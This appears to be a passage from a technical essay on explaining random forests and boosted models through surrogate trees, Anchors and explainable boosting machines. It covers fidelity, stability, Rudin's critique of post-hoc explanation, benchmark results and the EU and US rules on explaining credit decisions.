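The rows that trained the ensemble are the easiest to use. A forest's probabilities for these rows lean toward their own labels, so out-of-bag predictions are a better choice. Held-out rows avoid this problem and come from the same population as future cases, but they can be scarce. State and colleagues set aside 30% of each table and trained the surrogate on 70% of those rows. On a German credit table with 1,000 rows, the surrogate had 210 rows to train on and agreed with the black box on 76.7% of new cases. On a census table with 48,842 rows, it had about 10,000 and agreed on 92.1%. The tables differ in other ways, so the number of rows may explain only part of the gap.

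Real rows also leave some combinations of feature values uncovered. None of the ten loans has both an income of at most 35 and a debt ratio of at most 0.36. A tree trained on the loan forest's probabilities for these loans tests income first and debt ratio second, and reproduces all ten probabilities with three leaves. But for an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.20, the tree predicts 0.07, while the forest predicts 0.67. Testing the tree on rows that lack the same combination would not reveal this error.

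Generated cases can fill such gaps. If the analyst draws income and debt ratio independently from the table, 15% of the generated applicants fall into the empty region. These cases are useful if poor applicants with little debt will apply, because the surrogate then needs to match the forest's predictions for them. Otherwise, part of the surrogate's limited size is wasted on predictions that never affect anyone.

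### TREPAN and active sampling

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that generates cases as the tree grows. They built it for neural networks, but it works with any model that can classify new cases. Ordinary trees have less data for each split as they get deeper. After four levels of splits, 500 rows spread evenly leave about 31 per node. TREPAN adds generated cases to each node so that it has at least 1,000 to consider before choosing a split. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node, and labels the case with the model's predicted class.

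TREPAN first expands the node where it expects to gain the most fidelity. It estimates the gain by multiplying the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those cases on which the tree and the model disagree. For example, it would expand a node that 10% of cases reach with 50% disagreement (0.05) before one that 40% reach with 10% disagreement (0.04). Splits can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which saves space but is harder to read.

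On four data sets, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. On heart-disease data, the TREPAN tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree trained directly on the outcomes. TREPAN did less well when Renard and colleagues used it to explain a forest of 200 trees that predicted the direction of US unemployment from 134 economic indicators. The forest was 82% accurate, but the surrogate trees, limited to ten nodes, agreed with it on only 71–74% of test cases. The data had about 700 rows and many correlated columns, so drawing each column's values independently may have produced many unrealistic months, but the experiment did not isolate the cause of the lower agreement.

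Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate more realistic cases. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data, which captures some of the correlation between features, and draw new cases from the part of the mixture that satisfies a node's conditions. An older method drew cases from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not reach the node, so if only one case in 100 reaches it, that method needs about 100 draws for each usable case.

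They proved that with enough generated cases, the extracted tree gets arbitrarily close to the tree that the greedy algorithm would grow from unlimited data. This guarantees stability, but a small greedy tree can still be a poor copy of the forest. When they extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest with 2,000 cases per split, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes matched between pairs of trees, compared with 22% for the older method. With 20,000 cases per split, the figures were 67% and 25%.

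They measured fidelity to random forests by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the forest's answers standing in for the true classes:

| Data set | Rows | Fidelity with generated cases | Fidelity of CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.900 | 0.818 |

The gain is large only on the table with the fewest rows for training CART. In regression, generated cases lowered the mean squared difference between CART's predictions and the forest's from 2.51 to 2.29 on fuel consumption and from 0.64 to 0.40 on student grades.

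Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree extracted from the diabetes forest classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a nail fungus, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on prevention. In the data, patients in this group with no previous visit did have a higher risk than those with one. Allocating preventive care by the forest's predictions would therefore have directed it away from people because they had already received some. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important features, so an importance ranking would have missed the pattern. The forest was weak, with an F1 score of 0.24 on the true outcomes, but the pattern was statistically significant in both the data and the forest.

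Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students questions about the extracted tree and about a rule list for the same forest. When asked which conditions mattered for one group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. Readers of an ordered list can easily forget that the order of its rules matters.

### Anchors explain one prediction with one rule

A surrogate for the whole ensemble may be wrong about the very case that someone asks about. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, instead look for a single rule that fits one prediction. A rule A is an anchor for a case x if x satisfies A and

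P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ, for cases z drawn at random subject to A

Here f is the model's predicted class and τ is the required precision, which the paper sets to 0.95. The algorithm can only estimate an anchor's precision from samples, so it guarantees that the precision reaches τ only with high probability, such as 95%. Among the anchors it finds, it selects the one with the highest coverage.

To draw z from a table, the algorithm keeps the values that the rule fixes and copies the others from a random row. For example, the loan forest predicts that a 30-year-old applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.40 will not repay. If the rule fixes only the low income, its precision is 50%, because half of the ten loans have a debt ratio of at most 0.36, and the forest predicts repayment when one of those ratios is copied. Fixing only the high debt ratio gives a precision of 30%. The search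 therefore starts with income and adds debt ratio, which raises the precision to 100%. If the algorithm had drawn only from real applicants with low incomes, all of whom have high debt ratios, income alone would have been enough. As with TREPAN, the rule depends on how the cases are generated.

Unlike a sufficient reason, an anchor only has to hold for most of the sampled cases. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) presents a way to check sampled explanations of boosted trees against the whole input space.

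For models with 400 boosted trees on three tables, anchors had an average precision of 94.8% to 99.3% on test data. A typical anchor covered 4.8% of cases on a table of released prisoners, 9.7% on the census table and 28.4% on a table of loans. Cases near the threshold need the most conditions. For example, one person in the census data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions. Anchors do not use the probability, so a reader would have to infer from the length of the rule that the case was close.

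State and colleagues compared anchors with rules from a depth-3 surrogate, on 100 people from the census table and an XGBoost model. They varied the minimum agreement with XGBoost that a rule had to reach:

| Required agreement | Anchors: conditions | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | Surrogate: people with a rule | Surrogate: precision | Surrogate: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
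| 0.80 | 1.6 | 88.7% | 23% | 81% | 96.4% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 1.7 | 89.3% | 23% | 76% | 97.4% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 93.0% | 17% | 70% | 97.9% | 69% |

Requiring higher precision made anchors longer and narrower. The surrogate's rules seem to become broader, but only because fewer people get a rule, and those who still do tend to be in large, easy groups. Anchors gave everyone a rule, although their average precision fell slightly short of the required 0.90 and 0.95. The surrogate's precision is better partly because it leaves out the difficult cases.

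### What does 92.1% agreement mean?

The surrogate in this comparison is a tree with at most eight leaves, trained on XGBoost's predicted classes. It agreed with XGBoost on 92.1% of held-out people. XGBoost predicted the true outcomes with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a random forest and 80.2% for a depth-3 tree trained directly on the outcomes.

The tree's 92.1% agreement with XGBoost should be compared with a baseline. In the census data, 76% of people earn $50,000 or less. A surrogate that predicted this for everyone would agree with XGBoost whenever XGBoost predicted it too, probably close to 76% of the time. The tree is clearly better than that, but much of its agreement comes from easy cases.

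The surrogate tree disagrees with XGBoost on the remaining 7.9% of predictions, which is more than XGBoost's accuracy lead of 4.9 percentage points over the directly trained tree. The surrogate can therefore match most of XGBoost's predictions and still be no more accurate than the direct tree. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the surrogate loses the whole lead if XGBoost is right in 81% of the disagreements. Based only on the agreement rate and XGBoost's accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy could be between 77% and 93%.

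The figure also doesn't show that training on XGBoost's predictions helped. To test that, one would compare the figure with the direct tree's rate of agreement with XGBoost, but the two accuracies only show that this rate is between 65% and 95%.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a case of high fidelity with poor accuracy. A linear surrogate of a neural network that predicted medical costs matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. On the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the costs. The gap arises because fidelity gives equal weight to all differences from the black box, including those that matter most for accuracy. This is also true for tree ensembles, though the size of the gap may not carry over to them, since this was a regression problem with a neural network.

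Deeper surrogates did slightly better on the census data, with agreement rising to 94.0% at depth four and 94.8% at depth five, which allows up to 32 leaves. The depth-3 tree is good enough to guess XGBoost's decision for most people, but its choice of features is weaker evidence of which features XGBoost used. For one high earner, the direct tree's rule used capital gains and age, while the surrogate's used capital gains and education. State and colleagues take this as a difference between the two models' reasons. However, a depth-3 tree can contain at most seven tests, and when two features split the data almost equally well, it could easily have chosen either. The missing age condition therefore doesn't show that XGBoost ignored this person's age.

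## Do extracted rules describe the ensemble, and would a readable model predict as well?

A small tree can agree with XGBoost on 92% of people and still test different features, so agreement alone doesn't show that extracted rules describe the ensemble. The rules need separate checks for fidelity (agreement with the ensemble's predictions), structural similarity (use of the same features), accuracy (agreement with the true outcomes), and stability (how little the rules change when extracted again from resampled data). Anyone who mainly wants accuracy and readability can instead train a readable model directly.

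### Every prediction right, with the wrong feature

Suppose an ensemble approves loans by income alone and refuses anyone earning 40 or less. The table also lists each applicant's credit-card limit, which the ensemble does not use.

| Applicant | Income | Card limit | Ensemble's decision | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22 | 1 | refuse | no |
| Q | 30 | 2 | refuse | no |
| R | 38 | 4 | refuse | yes |
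| S | 45 | 6 | approve | yes |
| T | 60 | 9 | approve | yes |
| U | 75 | 12 | approve | yes |

The surrogate "approve if the card limit is above 5" has a fidelity of 100% and, like the ensemble, is right about five of the six applicants. Its structural similarity to the ensemble is zero because the two models share no features. It is also unstable, because income and card limit separate the ensemble's decisions equally well, and a tree algorithm trained on those decisions chooses between them by column order or a random tie-break.

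More test data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because income and card limit rise together. The models differ on someone who has just moved to the country and has an income of 55 and a card limit of 1. The surrogate would also mislead Q, because the ensemble would still refuse the loan if Q obtained a higher card limit. In an audit, the reverse could happen, with the ensemble using a forbidden feature and the surrogate using a harmless one correlated with it. A simple check is to rerun the ensemble after changing only the card limit, which would leave all its decisions the same.

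### Two ways to measure structure

Mairhöfer and colleagues measure the structural similarity of a rule set and a forest by the share of the table's features that only the rule set or only the tree uses, averaged over the trees. If a table has ten features, a tree might use four and the rule set three, with two in common. Three features then differ, so the distance for that tree is 0.3. Adding 90 features that neither uses would reduce it to 0.03. The measure also ignores thresholds and how often a feature appears.

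Bonasera and Carrizosa use a stricter test, the share of the forest's trees that have at least one exact condition in common with the extracted rules. They also compare the rules' features with the forest's most important ones, using an F1 score. These are their averages for 14 two-class data sets:

| Method | Predictions that differ from the forest's | Trees sharing a condition | Overlap with top features (F1) |
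|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 10.7% | 35.5% | 0.55 |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% | 0.26 |
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.57 |
| Node harvest | 17.9% | 11.2% | 0.15 |

SIRUS had the highest fidelity but shared conditions with the fewest trees. Its overlap with the top features was also the highest, so the low score for shared conditions doesn't mean it used the wrong features. SIRUS places thresholds only at quantiles, so its conditions probably seldom match the forest's exactly. The integer program selects rules whose splits recur in the forest, which almost guarantees a good score for shared conditions. RuleFit's result is more worrying, because it reproduced 90% of the forest's predictions with little overlap in features.

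### Twelve methods compared

In 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They ran 12 methods on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark data sets, and added an ordinary decision tree trained on the true outcomes as a reference. The methods included inTrees, SIRUS, node harvest, RuleFit, several kinds of surrogate tree and a linear model. In this study, SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit also worked as surrogates, growing new trees on the forest's predictions instead of taking rules from the forest itself.

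Two of the methods are meant to represent the forest with a single tree. The most representative tree is the tree in the forest with the smallest average distance to the others. The artificial representative tree is a new tree built split by split to be as close as possible to the whole forest. Another method, SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable models), grows a small tree with a separate linear model in each leaf. A conditional inference tree uses a statistical test to choose the feature for each split, which avoids CART's preference for features with many possible thresholds.

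These methods ranked highest on the benchmark data:

| Aim | Regression (28 data sets) | Classification (39 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Match the forest's use of features | most representative tree | most representative tree |
| Use few splits or conditions | artificial representative tree | artificial representative tree |
| Predict the true outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

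No method was best on every measure. In classification, conditional inference trees came second for matching the forest's predictions, followed by CART trees trained on those predictions. inTrees did best on the smallest tables and on those with the most features. Conditional inference trees did best on tables with few features, and CART did best on the largest tables. These patterns come from groups of 13 data sets, so they are weak grounds for choosing a method.

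Surprisingly, inTrees matched the forest best even though it fits its rules to the true outcomes. Its conditions come from the forest, and an accurate forest's predictions mostly agree with the outcomes. But inTrees did poorly in two simulations with ten classes, where the task was to recognize digits on a faulty display. The benchmarks may have hidden this weakness because Mairhöfer and colleagues merged all classes with less than 20% of the rows before training, which left no benchmark table with more than five classes.

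SLIM matched the forest's predictions best on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. The study counted only SLIM's splits, which makes it seem compact, but with five leaves and 20 features, the linear models in its leaves could contain as many as 105 numbers. A single linear model ranked among the best three on 14 data sets. Mairhöfer and colleagues prefer it when it does about as well, because the same coefficients apply to every case.

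The most representative tree won on structure partly by design, since the method selects the tree whose features are most like those of the other trees, and the study's measure rewards nearly the same thing. The tree was also very large. In one simulation, only eight of 100 features affected the outcome, which makes it possible to check what each method used:

| Method | Relevant features used (of 8) | Noise features used (of 92) |
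|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |
| Linear model | 8 | 22 |
| Most representative tree | 8 | 92 |

The most representative tree had 671 splits and tested every noise feature (medians over 100 repetitions). Testing noise features is a serious fault if the aim is to learn what affects the outcome. It is less clearly a fault if the aim is to describe the forest, because the forest's trees also split on noise. A rule set that leaves the noise out therefore describes the data better than it describes the model.

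In the simulated team game from Deng's paper, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but had low structural similarity. The artificial representative tree and inTrees matched the predictions almost as well, and both used only the two players that mattered. A method can therefore match a forest's predictions closely while using the wrong features.

In the study, training a tree on the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes gave no consistent advantage in accuracy. Two of the study's CART trees differed only in this respect. In the digit simulations, the tree trained on the forest's predictions had a higher macro F1 than the other tree without noise features, but a lower one with them.

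### How far to trust the rankings

Mairhöfer and colleagues report that nodes in their forests had to contain at least 10% of the training rows. Such forests have few, large leaves, so they are easier to imitate than Breiman's fully grown ones. But this setting is hard to reconcile with a tree of 671 splits. With 5,000 training rows, each node would need at least 500, so each level of the tree could hold at most ten nodes and the tree would need about 70 levels. In their benchmark results, the researchers also describe the most representative tree as an unconstrained tree from the forest. So it is unclear how smooth the forests were and how well the rankings apply to the forests people normally train.

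The researchers mostly used default or recommended settings and didn't tune them for individual data sets. They also limited most surrogate trees to about ten leaves. The main results are ranks, which don't show how far ahead the winner was. In classification, fidelity meant agreement on the predicted class, so the study doesn't show how well any method reproduces a forest's probabilities. All the classification benchmarks had 5,000 rows or fewer.

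Several methods often failed to run. Node harvest produced results on only 13 of the 28 regression data sets, and the artificial representative tree and RuleFit each exceeded the 24-hour limit on some large ones. Half of the methods had no usable implementation for classification. CRAN, the main repository for R software, removed the node harvest package in 2022 and the inTrees and SIRUS packages in January 2026, after their maintainers left problems unresolved. CRAN still archives the old versions, but anyone who builds a system on them would have to maintain the code.

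### Would new data give the same rules?

Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend checking stability but left it to future work. Other studies provide evidence for only a few methods. SIRUS kept five or six of its seven rules on different parts of the *Titanic* data. When Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from the same forest, about half of the corresponding nodes matched between trees.

The name of Bonasera and Carrizosa's "stability" score can mislead, because the score counts how many of a rule's splits recur within one forest. All the trees in a forest come from the same table, so a split that exists because of a few unusual rows can recur in many of them. Testing stability under resampling requires drawing a new sample of rows, retraining the forest and extracting the rules again. It also helps to repeat the extraction with the forest unchanged. If the rules vary as much as they did after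 retraining, the extraction method is the main source of the instability.

Rules can also be stable in how they group cases but not in the features they use, or the reverse. An earlier comparison that Mairhöfer and colleagues cite used the Rand index, the share of all pairs of cases that two trees either both put in the same leaf or both separate. In the card-limit example, a tree that splits on income and one that splits on card limit form the same two groups, so their Rand index is 1 even though they share no features. If a retrained tree moved applicant R to the approved group, five of the 15 pairs would change and the index would fall to 0.67, even if the tree still used income. A lender that needs consistent reasons should therefore compare the features and thresholds directly.

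### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018, journal version 2019) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. One argument is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some people, who can't know they are affected. The census surrogate agrees with XGBoost in 92.1% of cases, so 79 people in 1,000 would get a rule that predicts the opposite of XGBoost's decision.

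Rudin also warns about correlated features. The news organization ProPublica modeled the COMPAS risk scores with race as an input and concluded that the scores depended on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS might instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The ProPublica model could then have the same problem as the card-limit surrogate, fitting the scores well but misrepresenting how COMPAS computes them.

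These arguments would be weaker if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin considers the trade-off between accuracy and readability largely a myth for tables with meaningful features. She cites a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offenses, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The example shows that COMPAS was unnecessarily opaque, but it is weaker evidence that readable models can match tree ensembles, because rearrest is hard for any model to predict.

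There are two main replies to Rudin's argument. The first is that the ensemble is sometimes more accurate, and a less accurate medical model also harms people. The strength of this reply depends on how much accuracy a readable model loses. The second is that the ensemble may already be in use, and an auditor or a court has to examine the model that made the decision, even if somebody could have built a better one. This doesn't refute Rudin's argument, which applies to the choice of a new model.

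### How explainable boosting machines work

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which grew out of work by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2013, is a good test case because it is readable but still uses boosted trees. Its log-odds score is a sum of separate terms:

F = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here b is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and the last sum covers a limited number of feature pairs. To learn the curves, the algorithm grows a very small tree on the first feature alone, adds a small fraction of its output to the score, and updates the errors. It does the same for each remaining feature in turn, then repeats the cycle thousands of times. The trees for a feature such as income use only that feature, so they add up to one step function that fits on a single graph. Afterward, the algorithm looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce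 the remaining error and learns a two-way table for each pair.

Suppose an applicant's score starts from a constant of 0.5. Income adds −1.5, debt ratio −0.6, age 0.2, and the pair of income and debt ratio −0.1. The total is −1.5 in log-odds, or a repayment probability of 0.18. These numbers are the model's whole calculation, so there is no fidelity to measure. If the model has no pair terms, the interventional SHAP value of income is the height of the income curve for this applicant minus its average height over the background data.

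Correlated features remain a problem. If income and card limit carry the same information, the EBM can divide the effect between their curves in many ways, and retraining can change the division. With many features and feature pairs, a reader also has dozens of graphs to study.

An EBM can't represent interactions among three or more features. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when an odd number of three yes/no features are present, and all eight combinations are equally common. The chance of "yes" is still 50% once you know any two of the features, so an EBM predicts 0.5 for every case. A tree of depth three can represent the pattern exactly.

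### How much accuracy an EBM loses

Erickson and colleagues included EBMs in the first version of TabArena, in 2025. These are the Elo ratings:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |

With default settings, the EBM is about as good as LightGBM and XGBoost. Tuning raises LightGBM by 244 points and the EBM by only 34, so a study that skips tuning could easily find that the readable model predicts as well as boosted trees. The best form of LightGBM should beat the best form of the EBM on about 80% of data sets, and even CatBoost's default form should beat it on 69%. The EBM is ahead of random forests in all three forms.

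The EBM's ratings are slightly too high. Its training sometimes ran past the one-hour limit applied to the other models. Every entry also averages several models, and an average of EBM probabilities is no longer a simple sum of curves. A single, readable EBM may therefore be somewhat less accurate.

TabArena's results for individual data sets show how much accuracy the EBM loses. Here are some for the tuned and ensembled forms, with AUC for classification (higher is better) and root mean squared error for regression (lower is better):

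| Data set | Measure | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Miami house prices | error | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 |
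| Noise from airfoils | error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 |

On the first three credit data sets, the EBM predicts almost as well as LightGBM. An AUC difference of 0.002 means LightGBM correctly orders two more pairs of good and bad borrowers in every 1,000. The gap on German credit is larger, but that data set has only 1,000 rows and the scores varied by about 0.02 between test splits. On at least 16 of TabArena's two-class data sets, the EBM's AUC was higher than LightGBM's or at most 0.005 lower.

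The EBM does much worse on the last three data sets. Its error is 23% higher than LightGBM's on house prices and 33% higher on airfoil noise. On the coupon data, LightGBM correctly orders 38 more pairs per 1,000. This is probably because these outcomes depend on combinations of several features, such as a house's location, size and age, though the benchmark didn't test this. The results fit Rudin's later, narrower claim that simple models do well when the outcome is noisy, as loan repayment is.

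The gap remained in 2026. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which reproduces TabArena's leaderboard as of June, gives the best EBM entry 1,272 points and LightGBM 1,433, so LightGBM should win 72% of their matches. The smaller lead may not mean that EBMs improved, because ratings depend on which other models are in the pool. TabPFN-3, then the best single model, had 1,673 points and should beat the EBM 91% of the time. As foundation models improve, choosing a readable model means giving up more accuracy on some tables than it did when boosted trees were the main alternative.

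These results support Rudin's advice to try a readable model first for a new credit model. For house prices or engineering data, the ensemble can be worth using despite its opacity, especially since a wrong prediction is less likely to keep someone from getting a loan or parole. A lender can train both models on its own data and measure the difference before deciding.

### What the law asks of a credit decision

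Neither EU nor US law requires lenders to use a readable model, but both give applicants a right to certain explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data.

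The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

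In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. The lender may not give as its only reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system used, and listing more than four is unlikely to help.

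The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. For an EBM without pair terms, the lender can do this by reading the curves, and the ranking is the same as the one from interventional SHAP values with all applicants as background. For a boosted model with interactions, the lender must first choose an attribution method, and the commentary accepts methods other than those it describes only if they give substantially similar results.

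A surrogate is a risky source of reasons under either law. In the card-limit example, the surrogate has perfect fidelity, but the reason it would give Q, that the card limit was too low, would be false because the ensemble never used the card limit.
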